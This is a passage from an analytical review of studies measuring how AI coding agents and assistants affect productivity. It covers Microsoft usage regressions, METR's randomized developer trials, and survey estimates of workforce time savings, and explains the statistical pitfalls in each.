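Several of these explanations can fit the same data. *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026) describes a survey in which 46 of 109 developers were "power users", who reported larger productivity gains than the rest. The power users may have been weaker programmers to begin with, had tasks that suited AI, or become better at using it through practice. They may also have liked AI, and so used it more and overrated its effect.

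### Command-line agents at Microsoft

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), who all work at Microsoft, studied engineers there from 5 January to 29 April 2026. The engineers could use either of two coding agents that take typed instructions, Anthropic's Claude Code or Copilot CLI, which is made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. The researchers had logs of each engineer's use, rather than having to infer it from traces in the code.

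To relate output to intensity, they took engineers who had used either tool at least once and had been merging code regularly before January. They then fitted a model for the number of pull requests an engineer merged in a week:

log(expected pull requests of engineer i in week w) = αᵢ + τ_w + β_d

Here *d* is the number of days the engineer used an agent that week, with five or more days grouped together. The engineer effect αᵢ and the week effect τ_w work like the developer and quarter effects in the regression by Daniotti and colleagues. Each β compares an engineer's weeks with *d* days of use to the same engineer's weeks with none. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks with three days of use and 50.1% more in weeks with five or more.

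This design controls for stable differences in skill, role and team, and for company-wide deadlines and holidays. It also avoids comparing adopters with people who never tried the tools, which matters because busier engineers were more likely to take them up. Engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had created none and, once they had tried it, 31% higher odds of using it regularly in the first two weeks.

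Comparing the same engineer's weeks does not remove the effect of busy weeks. Suppose an engineer merges one pull request and opens an agent every working day, and the agent has no effect. She merges five pull requests in a full week and three in a week with two days of leave, so the full week has 67% more output and two more days of use. The week effect can't correct for leave that only she took. The increase in output with days of use also suggests that busy weeks may explain part of the difference. If every day of use had the same proportional effect, 15% more output at three days would imply about 26% more at five, roughly half the figure in the data. Agents may well become more useful when people work with them all week, but the top category also includes weeks in which engineers worked at the weekend.

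Murphy-Hill and colleagues say that weeks of heavy use may have had easier tasks, and they call the gradient an association. Engineers had long had GitHub Copilot in their code editors, including in weeks when they used no agents, so the gradient concerns the use of agents in addition to other AI tools.

The same paper gives a second estimate that is less sensitive to busy weeks. The researchers predicted how much active engineers who used an agent in the week of 5 January would have merged without it. They based the prediction on the output of colleagues who never used either tool, and fitted it to the previous fifteen months. Over the next 115 days, the adopters merged 24.0% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). When the researchers repeated the analysis as if adoption had happened in October 2025, the estimate was −1.1%, close to the expected zero.

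Ordinary swings between busy and quiet weeks make output look high in heavy-use weeks and low in light-use weeks, but these swings largely cancel out over four months. An increase in the four-month average is therefore better evidence that the agents raised output than a difference between heavy-use and light-use weeks. The increase could still overstate the agents' effect if engineers who started using an agent in early January were also starting unusually productive projects.

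### Holding working time constant

The model for command-line agents follows an earlier one that deals with busy weeks more directly, from *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* by Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026). They studied 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks of 2025, when the main tool was GitHub Copilot in the code editor. Their model includes engineer and week effects, as well as the hours each person spent in a code editor and in a web browser each week. They also dropped weeks with less than ten hours of computer activity, which removes most holidays.

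| Copilot suggestions, prompts and acceptances in the week | Share of weeks | Pull requests, compared with weeks of no use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | |
| 1 to 41 | 22.6% | +21.0% |
| 42 to 164 | 22.5% | +39.4% |
| 165 or more | 22.4% | +40.5% |

Engineers completed more pull requests in heavy-use weeks even when they had spent about as long coding. Almost all of the increase was already present in weeks of moderate use. When the researchers counted days of use instead of interactions, the figure for the heaviest weeks rose to 54%. They point out that days of use depend more on attendance, so some of the 50% in the command-line study may come from counting days.

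Controlling for coding hours also changes the meaning of the estimate. Suppose Copilot lets an engineer finish four pull requests in 20 hours of coding instead of 30, and she spends the other ten hours in design meetings. Her output hasn't changed, but the model compares it with output in weeks of equal coding time, so the estimate shows a gain from Copilot. Heilman and colleagues call their estimate an efficiency effect and argue that it is a lower bound on the total effect on output. That is right only if engineers spend the time they save on work that leads to pull requests.

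Hours at the keyboard also don't measure how easy a week's tasks were or how well the engineer was working. The researchers checked whether people wrote more code in heavy-use weeks because they reviewed less of their colleagues' code, but reviews rose too. This counts against a simple swap between the two activities, though a good week would also raise both. The timing of use is more informative. The previous week's use had almost no relation to output once the model included the current week's use, and the following week's use had a slightly negative one. A productive spell lasting several weeks would have made these relations positive, so the main remaining concern is that shorter productive spells raised both use and output.

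### A company that set out to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows the company from January 2024 to April 2026, using its logs of two AI coding tools. The main sample has 564 developers, of whom 451 used the tools at some point. Monthly pull requests per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

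The announcement itself seems to have had little effect. In the simplest model, output across the company was only about 10% higher after June 2025 once the researchers accounted for AI adoption. Output rose more clearly when each developer first used one of the tools. Before that month, future adopters' output had followed a similar trend to their colleagues'. It then rose immediately. Three months after first use, it was 1.32 times its level in the month before first use. It was 1.27 times that level after six months and 1.41 times after nine.

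He and colleagues split this gain into a jump of about 12% at first use and further growth with the number of lines AI had written for the developer so far. At the amount of use typical of April 2026, the two together make output 1.46 times as high. Their main model uses the logarithm of accumulated lines, so early use contributes most of the growth. The published coefficients imply that a typical user had accumulated roughly 50,000 lines and that the first 1,000 supplied almost two thirds of the growth. Under a square-root curve, which fits slightly better, later lines account for more of the gain, and output is 1.59 times as high.

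After first using AI, the heaviest quarter of users produced about three times as much as before, average users produced 5 to 26% more, and light users produced no more. This is weak evidence that heavy use triples output. The researchers grouped people by how much they used AI after adopting it, and someone who ships a lot of code will accumulate many AI-written lines even if the tool does not increase their output. Heavy users' output had also fluctuated sharply before they adopted AI, so He and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive.

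The average gain also depends on the method. The table gives the estimated increase in pull requests after adoption as a single figure for all later months.

| Method | Increase |
|---|---|
| Each developer before and after first use, with one company-wide shift in June 2025 | 42% |
| The same, with a separate effect for every calendar month | 22% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, in which only people not yet using AI serve as the comparison | 18% |
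| Borusyak and colleagues' method, with the same restriction | 14% |

Neither of the last two estimates is statistically significant at the 5% level. Output rose steeply across the whole company in early 2026, and these methods attribute more of that rise to the date than to AI use. He and colleagues think the methods understate an effect that grows with use. That is plausible, since better AI models and automated code review reached everyone at about the same time, but the logs provide no way to separate the effects of these changes from those of anything else that happened at the company that spring. Some developers in the comparison group may also have used AI. Of the 113 with no recorded use, 36 had written at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made. Counting them as users raises the first estimate from 42% to about 51%.

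### Did developers game the target?

The median pull request at this company grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people were splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a manager's target for pull requests. He and colleagues also sorted pull requests by type. At April 2026 levels of use, new features had risen 2.1 times and bug fixes 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, so the increase didn't consist mainly of routine maintenance.

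Longer hours explain only part of the gain. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month at the end, up from 14.1, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The extra days account for about a third of the jump at first use and at most a fifth of the total gain. The timing of the jump is also evidence against gaming, because developers who didn't use AI faced the same target. Developers could still have changed their habits in the same month they started using AI, and a comparison based on the month of first use would then attribute the effects of both changes to AI.

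These checks make crude gaming unlikely, but they do not measure the value of the added code. AI may write longer code to do the same job, and some of the bug fixes may repair mistakes AI made. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that undid earlier pull requests did not rise, which suggests that quality did not drop suddenly, but this measure would miss code that is merely hard to maintain.

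### Falling activity in open-source projects

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report an apparently opposite result in *From Conversation to Contribution*. They collected public projects whose developers had saved their conversations with AI coding assistants, and used the first saved conversation as each project's adoption date. In the 608 projects that were already on GitHub by that date, mean monthly commits fell from 19.2 before adoption to 7.7 after, and the median fell from 4.8 to 1.0.

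Most software projects eventually become inactive, whatever tools people use. Suppose a developer makes 15, 25 and 30 commits in the first three months of a project, then 12, 6, 3 and 1 as it nears completion. If she saves her first AI conversation in the third month, which the comparison leaves out, her average falls from 20 commits a month before adoption to 5.5 after, even if AI changed nothing. This biases the estimated effect of AI downwards, because people tend to adopt AI while a project is active and the "after" period contains its decline. About 90% of the projects in the full collection dated from 2025 or later, so many had only a short burst of early work before adoption.

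Fang and colleagues therefore fitted a second model, which accounts for each project's age and for trends before and after adoption. In the main group, commits rose before adoption, showed no reliable jump at adoption, and later declined, though the decline was not statistically significant. In a subset of 114 more established projects, activity rose briefly and then declined significantly. The researchers do not claim that AI caused either pattern. The study has no comparison group of similar projects that never adopted AI, so how projects normally develop remains a good explanation.

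Recorded AI use also declines in the months after adoption. The share of commits that included a saved conversation fell from 32.8% in the first month to 4.4% after a year. Low activity and low recorded use therefore occur in the same months, and a before-and-after average treats both as results of adoption.

The studies also differ in their unit of analysis, which is the developer in the study by He and colleagues and the project in the study by Fang and colleagues. A developer who finishes a project sooner with AI and starts another will make fewer commits to the first but perhaps more in total. The fall from 19.2 to 7.7 could therefore occur whether AI makes individual developers more productive, less productive or neither.

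### Why similar trends are not enough

Most of these studies use some form of difference-in-differences, which assumes that the groups would have changed by the same amount without AI (*parallel trends*). *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) showed that this assumption is enough to estimate the effect of the amount of use each group chose, but not the effect of using more.

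Suppose a firm introduces an AI assistant. Over the next six months, weekly output rises by one task among people who don't use it, by five among those who use it one day a week, and by nine among those who use it four days a week. If everyone's output would have risen by one task without AI, then use added four tasks for the light users and eight for the heavy users. To conclude that three more days of use add four tasks, we would also need to know how much AI would have added for the light users at four days a week, or for the heavy users at one, and nobody has observed either.

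| | Effect of one day a week | Effect of four days a week |
|---|---|---|
| Light users | 4 tasks | Not observed |
| Heavy users | Not observed | 8 tasks |

Heavy users may be people who get a lot out of even one day. Write ATT(d | g) for the average effect of *d* days on people who chose *g* days. The difference between the two known effects then has two parts:

ATT(4 | 4) − ATT(1 | 1) = [ATT(4 | 4) − ATT(1 | 4)] + [ATT(1 | 4) − ATT(1 | 1)]

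If AI adds eight tasks for heavy users, who use it on four days, and four tasks for light users, who use it on one, the difference is four tasks. If one day of use would have added seven tasks for heavy users, that difference can be split as 8 − 4 = (8 − 7) + (7 − 4). The first bracket, one task, is the effect of the three extra days on heavy users. The second, three tasks, is selection on gains, the difference between what heavy and light users get from the same single day. In an extreme case, everybody has already chosen the amount at which further use stops helping. Heavier users still produce more than lighter users, even though nobody would gain from using AI more.

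To interpret the difference between heavier and lighter users as an effect of heavier use, researchers need a stronger assumption, which Callaway and colleagues call *strong parallel trends*. For every amount of use, the average outcome among people who chose that amount must have changed by as much as the whole workforce's would have if everyone had used it. Researchers can't test this by checking whether the groups' outcomes moved in parallel before AI arrived, because nobody was using AI then and the earlier data don't show who would gain most from it.

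The coefficient from a regression on days of use mixes the comparison of users with non-users and the comparison of heavy with light users, as Yu (2026) explains in *Two Margins in Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*. If the firm has equal numbers of light and heavy users, the first comparison gives 2.4 tasks per day of use and the second gives 1.3. The regression gives 2.0 if half the staff are non-users and 1.6 if a tenth are, even though AI has the same effect on each group in both cases. Yu recommends reporting the two comparisons separately and shows how to put limits on selection on gains. In this example, if heavy users gain at most two tasks more than light users from a single day of use, heavy users' extra three days must add at least two tasks.

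The same reasoning applies to the Microsoft gradient, except that it concerns differences between weeks instead of people. An engineer may use an agent on five days in a week full of tasks that suit it and on one day in a week of tasks that don't. Using it on five days in the second week might achieve very little.

### What to check in a study of heavy and light use

Before accepting that heavier use caused higher output, a reader should look for the following:

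- **A result where there should be none.** Heilman and colleagues repeated their analysis with AI use in Word, Teams and other office programs, which should hardly affect pull requests, and found a nearly flat line. An engineer's use of GitHub Copilot also predicted only 1 to 2% more pull requests by teammates, which makes shared team deadlines an unlikely explanation.
- **Several measures of output.** In the same data, pull requests that changed seven or more files rose by 70% in the heaviest weeks, the opposite of what splitting would produce. Measures of whether the work was any good are rarer and more valuable.
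- **Intensity measured before the outcome.** If researchers sort people by how much they used AI during the period they are studying, success can lead to use as easily as use to success.
- **Results with and without working time.** The two versions answer different questions, and a large gap between them suggests that hours matter a great deal.
- **A comparison group that lasts.** At the company with the doubling target, only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last model release in the study, too few to say much about what the rest would have done without it.

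## Experiments when most people already use AI

Random assignment removes the self-selection that can bias comparisons of heavy and light users. But a trial needs a control group, and in many jobs few people are now willing to work without AI. Researchers can either give people another AI tool or take away the AI they already use, and these two designs estimate different effects.

### Adding a tool or taking AI away

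Jonas, a hypothetical analyst, needs ten hours to write a market report without AI. He needs seven with the chatbot he already uses, and six if his firm also buys him a new AI assistant.

| Comparison | Hours | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New assistant and chatbot, against chatbot alone | 6 and 7 | −14% |
| Chatbot alone, against no AI | 7 and 10 | −30% |
| New assistant and chatbot, against no AI | 6 and 10 | −40% |

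The 14% is the relevant figure for a firm deciding whether to buy the assistant, while the 30% is relevant to someone who wants to know how much AI already contributes to Jonas's work. When Microsoft began offering its developers GitHub Copilot in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, few of them had another AI tool, so the effect of the licence was close to the effect of AI. Now a licence can have a small effect even where AI has a large one. The licence's effect can also shrink if Jonas's chatbot gets better while the assistant stays the same.

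Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that added a tool. In March 2026 the company recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents, and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of its own agent, Claude Code. After six months they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but they had not submitted or posted more papers. The control group used AI too:

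| Used AI for | Given Claude Code | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 34% | 25% |
| Analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Robustness checks | 39% | 28% |

Dividing the 14% by the nine-point gap in AI use for data cleaning would suggest that using AI raises the number of projects by more than 150%, which isn't credible. Many people in both groups would have used some AI for these tasks anyway, and for them Claude Code may have replaced a chatbot. The nine-point gap doesn't include that switch, but the 14% includes any effect it had.

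The control group was probably adopting coding agents as well. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of these agents rose from 20% in March to 40% in October. The trial also excluded everyone who had adopted agents early, so its result applies to people who had not.

Firms can get a cleaner comparison if they randomise before a general release. Bloom and Moore (2026) registered a study of such a trial at a large technology company, *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*. Over several quarters in 2024 and 2025, the company gave randomly chosen sales and support staff AI tools, including assistants that listen to calls and suggest what to say, then released them to everyone. Take-up is one of the main outcomes, but there are no results yet. A company can run such a trial only once for each tool, and the control group may still use other AI.

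### METR's trial of early 2025

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known trial that took AI away, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed real tasks they planned to do, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it disallowed.

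Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the developers' forecasts suggest that the allowed tasks happened to be somewhat harder. The researchers therefore fitted

log(time) = α + β × AI allowed + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

and calculated the 19% from β. The result belongs to its period. Developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they worked on very large projects that they knew extremely well. It is no guide to the coding agents of late 2026.

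Developers could use any AI tool or none on allowed tasks, so the 19% is an ITT effect of access. In screen recordings of 44 allowed tasks, developers did not prompt an AI model in 16.4%. In recordings of 54 disallowed tasks, they used AI in three, at least once apparently by accident. If the recordings are typical, permission raised the share of tasks done with AI by about 78 percentage points. Dividing the effect in logs by this difference gives 0.174 ÷ 0.78 = 0.223, so tasks took about 25% longer where permission led to use. The exclusion restriction may well fail, because AI autocomplete isn't counted as use in the 16.4% figure, and developers had it on for the vast majority of allowed tasks.

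Optional help can slow people down if they don't notice that it is unhelpful, because they then have no reason to stop using it. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the cut had been 20%.

Results elsewhere could also differ a lot from those of a single small trial. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses the trial, allowing AI's effect to vary between studies as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. It estimates a 66 to 79% probability that AI slowed such work on average, and one of its intervals runs from 55% less time to 193% more. Because there is only one study, the width of that interval comes mostly from the assumed variation, but some allowance for variation is sensible.

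The results of taking AI away also become harder to interpret as people grow used to it. Becker and colleagues point out that developers' unaided skills may weaken with long use of AI. If Jonas is out of practice and now needs 12 hours instead of ten to write a report without AI, a trial would measure a saving of five hours rather than three. That figure is the time he would lose if the chatbot failed, but it overstates the time he saved by adopting it.

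### The follow-up and the tasks that never entered it

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. The trial had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but by February 2026 METR had decided that the data were unreliable, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| | Early 2025 | Follow-up, returning developers | Follow-up, new developers |
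|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in task time with AI allowed | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than its first trial had found, but regards the new data as very weak evidence of how much more. Some developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30 to 50% told METR (2026) that they had withheld some tasks from the trial for the same reason, though the share of tasks withheld is unknown. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

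Suppose, for example, that Kavita has ten tasks, each of which takes her ten hours without AI. AI saves her one hour on six of them and six hours on the other four. With AI, all ten would take 6 × 9 + 4 × 4 = 70 hours instead of 100, a saving of 30%. But she is unwilling to do the last four without AI, so she submits only the first six to the trial. A coin toss then decides whether she uses AI for each one. Each task takes nine hours with AI and ten without, so the trial finds a saving of 10% rather than the 30% she would save across all ten.

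The coin toss was fair, and Kavita followed it every time. Intention-to-treat analysis can't account for her four missing tasks, because they were never assigned to a group, unlike the children who refused the injection in Bell's vaccine trial, and the researchers have no times for them. The 10% is an unbiased estimate for the tasks she submitted. A thousand more tasks chosen in the same way would make that estimate more precise without extending it to the tasks she left out.

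The error in the −4% estimate for new developers depends on how much work they withheld and how much time AI would have saved on it. The table adds the withheld work back in under different assumptions, treating the −4% as a change in total hours.

| Withheld share of work, in hours without AI | If AI halves the time on withheld work | If AI cuts it by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −9% | −12% |
| 20% | −13% | −19% |
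| 40% | −22% | −34% |

None of these figures allows for the developers who stayed away altogether, and they may be the people AI helps most.

The bias is downward only if developers can tell which tasks AI helps with, and those in the first trial misjudged even whether AI was saving them time. But picking out the tasks where AI helps most is easier than estimating an average saving, and a developer is unlikely to mistake two hours for 20. METR's view that its estimates are probably lower bounds therefore seems reasonable.

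### Lower pay, unfinished tasks and parallel agents

Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the selection worse, since a developer who dislikes working without AI may accept it for $150 but not for $50. METR thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more, but the pay cut still means that differences between the two trials can't be attributed to better AI alone. Looking only at the ten returning developers only partly solves the problem, because six of the original 16 did not return and the ten who did could still choose which tasks to submit.

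Other tasks were randomly assigned but never finished. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the long ones, the remaining tasks without AI are unusually quick, and AI looks less useful than it is. In this case the intention-to-treat principle offers a remedy, at least in theory, because the researchers know which tasks are missing and can press or pay developers to finish them. The problem was minor in the first trial, where developers ran out of time for seven tasks that disallowed AI and six that allowed it.

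Agents also made it hard to say how long a task took. A developer might spend ten minutes briefing an agent, work on something else for 50 minutes while it runs, and then spend ten minutes checking the result. She has spent 20 minutes on the task, but 70 minutes have passed. If the task takes an hour by hand, AI either cut the time by two thirds or lengthened it by a sixth, depending on which number she reports.

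Estimates of time saved can be very large when they count only the time a person spends attending to a task. METR (2026) used January 2026 transcripts from seven of its own technical staff to estimate that tasks done with Claude Code would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. Running several agents at once may have contributed to the higher figures. METR treats these estimates as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain, which is probably much smaller.

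One reason is that people take on different work when they have AI. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. That is a tenfold saving of time, but she would never have spent ten hours on it. If the dashboard is worth about as much to her as two hours of her usual work, AI has only doubled the value of her hour. An analysis of task substitution by METR (2026) makes the same point about broad categories of work, because people with AI probably move towards different tasks within each category. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) therefore asked how much more value they created with AI instead of how much faster they worked. That is a better question, but people still have to imagine their work without AI to answer it, which the developers in the 2025 trial did badly.

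### Short trials and fixed tasks

Researchers can assign the tasks so that participants cannot withhold any. They can also keep the trial short and pay well, since more people will accept an hour without AI than six months. METR lists both approaches among its options, and the Middlebury experiment described earlier kept its control group off AI in this way.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared people with and without AI on four set tasks. Those with AI scored 25% more points on average and 61% more points per minute, but the difference in time taken was not statistically significant. Dividing the averages would imply that people with AI took about 22% less time (1.25 ÷ 1.61 = 0.78). This is only a rough estimate, because an average of ratios generally differs from the ratio of the averages, but it suggests that "no significant difference" in time should not be read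 as no difference.

Fixed tasks are less realistic because a task that a stranger can start at once and a marker can grade reliably leaves out much of what makes a job hard, such as knowing why a colleague wrote the code that way. Becker and colleagues let developers bring their own tasks for this reason. An hour is also too short for anyone to reorganise their work around AI.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that testing a new model on 50 one-hour tasks costs roughly $10,000, and perhaps ten times that with experts in a valuable field. Finding people to work without AI is a bigger obstacle than the cost. The post suggests using old records of how long tasks took people unaided instead, but those tasks are going out of date and AI can now do many of them alone.

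Another option in the post is to compare people using one AI model with people using a newer one, so that nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published at the end of November, describes a METR pilot that tried this by randomly assigning participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. All participants had eight hours of active human time to make the same script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

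Counting active hours avoids confusion about how to treat the time an agent spends working alone. It also favours a model that can work for longer between instructions, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure human time. But the pilot had no group without AI, so we cannot tell from it how much faster Fable 5 makes people than they would be without AI. If Opus 4.6 had already made people twice as fast on this task, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast, but if Opus 4.6 had made no difference, Fable 5 would make them 1.8 times as fast.

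Comparisons of successive models may also exaggerate progress. AI companies train new models on work that is easy to specify and check, which is also the kind of work that makes a good test. And people stop doing some tasks by hand once a model can do them, so a set of tasks chosen before a release soon stops resembling the work people do.

### Randomising people instead of tasks

Researchers could also randomly assign each developer to do all of their work with AI or all of it without. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks but more reason to refuse to take part, because those assigned to work without AI would lose it for the whole trial rather than for half their tasks.

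This design needs more people too. One person's tasks resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of tasks from different people. With *m* tasks per person and a correlation ρ between the times of one person's tasks, *n* tasks are worth only

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. If 57 developers did 14 tasks each and ρ were 0.2, their 798 tasks would be worth about 220. Randomising task by task avoids this loss, because it compares each developer's tasks with others by the same developer.

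If people choose their tasks after random assignment, time per task is also a poor outcome measure, because those with AI may choose different tasks. Researchers would do better to measure everything a person produces over the period, as Anthropic did when it counted projects and papers.

### Randomising how people use AI

When everyone already has the same tool, researchers can randomly assign how people use it or what training they get. Nobody has to give up AI, so people who depend on it have no special reason to avoid the study. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. All five researchers worked for Microsoft, and all the employees had Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

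The employees worked in 194 pairs on two exercises. In the joint exercise, each pair had half an hour to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the business. Half the pairs worked however they liked. The others had to meet by video, talk the plan through aloud, and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. In the individual exercise, each person wrote a response to three concerns about AI. Beforehand, those who had worked however they liked got ordinary training in Copilot's features, and the others got training in treating AI as a "thought partner".

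| | Free use, ordinary training | Set procedure, partner training |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that submitted a plan | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average score of submitted plans, out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| People who submitted a response | 123 of 194 | 87 of 194 |
| Average score of submitted responses, out of 20 | 17.3 | 18.1 |
| Perfect scores, as a share of submitted responses | 62% | 77% |
| Perfect scores, as a share of everyone assigned | 39% | 35% |

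Fewer pairs finished under the set procedure, and their plans scored about five points lower. Because some plans are missing, Farach and colleagues estimate that the true loss could be between 3.3 and 7.0 points. The AI model that graded the plans tended to favour longer ones, and plans from the set procedure were shorter, but a loss of 3.3 points remains after adjusting for length.

Of the 62 pairs that submitted a plan and reported how they had worked, only 22 had followed the procedure by meeting and using Copilot together. Dividing the five-point loss by that share would not give a valid estimate of the effect of following the procedure. The exclusion restriction fails because 23 of the pairs had been unable to meet at all, and trying to meet must have used up some of their half hour. The division would also imply a loss of 14 points, which would put the average pair below the lowest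 possible score.

The result for partner training is much weaker. The difference in average scores was not statistically significant, partly because 68% of all responses got full marks. The researchers then compared the shares with perfect scores, a test they chose after seeing the data, and the result favored partner training, 77% to 62%. But those shares include only people who submitted something. The last row of the table, calculated from the researchers' figures, includes everyone randomly assigned to each group, and by that measure the people with partner training did slightly worse.

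Another flaw in the design is that every pair with free use worked in the morning and every pair with the set procedure worked in the afternoon, so random assignment could not separate the effect of the procedure from that of the time of day. Farach and colleagues argue that time of day rarely affects performance by even a third as much as the gap in the plans' scores, so tiredness alone is unlikely to explain that gap. Tiredness could more easily explain a small difference in the individual exercise, which came at the end of a long day.

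The people who got partner training had also just struggled with the set procedure, which may have lowered their mood or energy. Randomizing the procedure and the training independently would have produced four groups and let the researchers estimate each effect separately with the same 388 people. Running all four groups in both the morning and the afternoon would have kept the time of day from biasing the comparison.

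## From individual users to a whole workforce

Trials usually measure how AI affects particular people doing particular tasks, but a government or large employer wants to know its effect across a whole workforce. That effect is usually much smaller, because many people don't use AI and those who do use it for only part of their jobs.

### From a 25% saving to a 1.5% saving

The average saving across a workforce is the product of three numbers:

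workforce saving = share of workers who use AI × share of their work they use it for × saving on that work

Suppose a firm has 100 employees, each with 40 hours of work a week. Forty of them use AI for 15% of their work, or six hours each, and it cuts the time for that work by 25%. They save 1.5 hours each, or 60 hours in total, which is 1.5% of the firm's 4,000 hours of work (0.40 × 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.015). A trial of the assisted tasks would find a saving of 25%, a survey of users 3.75%, and an audit of the whole firm 1.5%. All three would be correct because they measure the saving as a share of different total hours.

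American survey data look similar. As noted earlier, 39.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work in a given week in the second quarter of 2026, and this use took up 6.3% of all work hours. According to The FRED Blog, it saved 2.2% of all work hours. Bick, Blandin and Deming explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that the estimate of time saved comes from asking users how many more hours they would have needed without AI and counting everyone else as saving nothing. If users work the same hours as other people, they spent about 16% of their work time using AI (6.3 ÷ 39.2) and saved about a third of an hour for each hour of use.

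The 0.34 corresponds to a time saving of about 26%, not 34%, because work that took one hour with AI would have taken 1.34 hours without it (0.34 ÷ 1.34). The 16% also counts hours after AI has shortened them, and without AI the same work would have filled about a fifth of users' time. Multiplying 39.2% by 16% by 26% gives 1.6%, well below the reported 2.2%, because the 16% is based on hours worked with AI and the 26% on the hours the same work would have taken without it.

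Multiplying simple averages can also understate the firm's savings when heavier users save more on each task. Suppose half the firm's 40 users rely on AI for 25% of their work and save 40% of the time on it, while the other half use it for 5% and save 10%. The averages are still 15% and 25%, but the firm now saves 2.1% of its hours instead of 1.5%. The formula gives the right answer if the firm weights each person's saving by how much work that person does with AI.

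Saved hours raise output only if people use them for other work. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) used late-2024 data, since revised, to estimate that saving 1.4% of hours would raise economy-wide productivity by 1.1%. It also noted that workers whose employers don't know about the saved time may spend it on leisure at work, which benefits them without raising output.

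### Most of the saved hours go to a few workers

An average of 2.2% could mean that everybody saves a little or that a few people save a lot. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a Northeastern University report published in November, found that a few people save a lot. It used an online survey of 20,275 American workers, conducted between June and August 2026.

| Group | Share of workers |
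|---|---|
| Do not use AI for work at least monthly | 55% |
| Use it at least monthly | 45% |
| Use it at least monthly and save an hour or more a week | 33% |
| Save eight or more hours a week | 9% |

The 55% includes people who have tried AI only once or twice. The 9% in the last row account for more than half of all the hours saved. If those 9% saved ten hours each, the other 24% who save at least an hour saved three each, and the remaining two thirds of workers saved nothing, the average would be about 1.6 hours per worker, but hardly anyone would save close to that amount.

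Because the savings are so concentrated, the average depends heavily on a small group. A trial with 200 people would include about 18 such heavy savers, and a few more or fewer by chance could noticeably change its result. A firm that loses them, or gives them work that AI can't help with, could lose half its savings with little change in its adoption rate. The value of the saved time is even more concentrated than the hours. When Lazer and colleagues valued each hour by household income, the top 10% of workers accounted for 68% of the total value.

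All these savings are self-reported. People who overestimate their savings are more likely to land in the top group, so errors can make savings look more concentrated than they are. If every user saved three hours but some guessed one and others guessed ten, the survey results would show a group of heavy savers that didn't exist. People can even be wrong about whether AI saved them time at all. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

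The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports a smaller group of workers with large savings. In its March 2026 survey, 55% of workers said they had used AI for at least one of 11 work tasks, and 70% of those, or about 38% of all workers, had used it in the previous week. The last column of the table applies this 38% share to the reported savings.

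| Hours saved in the previous week | Share of that week's users | Share of all workers |
|---|---|---|
| More than four | 15% | 6% |
| Three to four | 15% | 6% |
| One to two | 31% | 12% |
| Less than one | 25% | 10% |
| None | 10% | 4% |
| AI made the work take longer | 3% | 1% |

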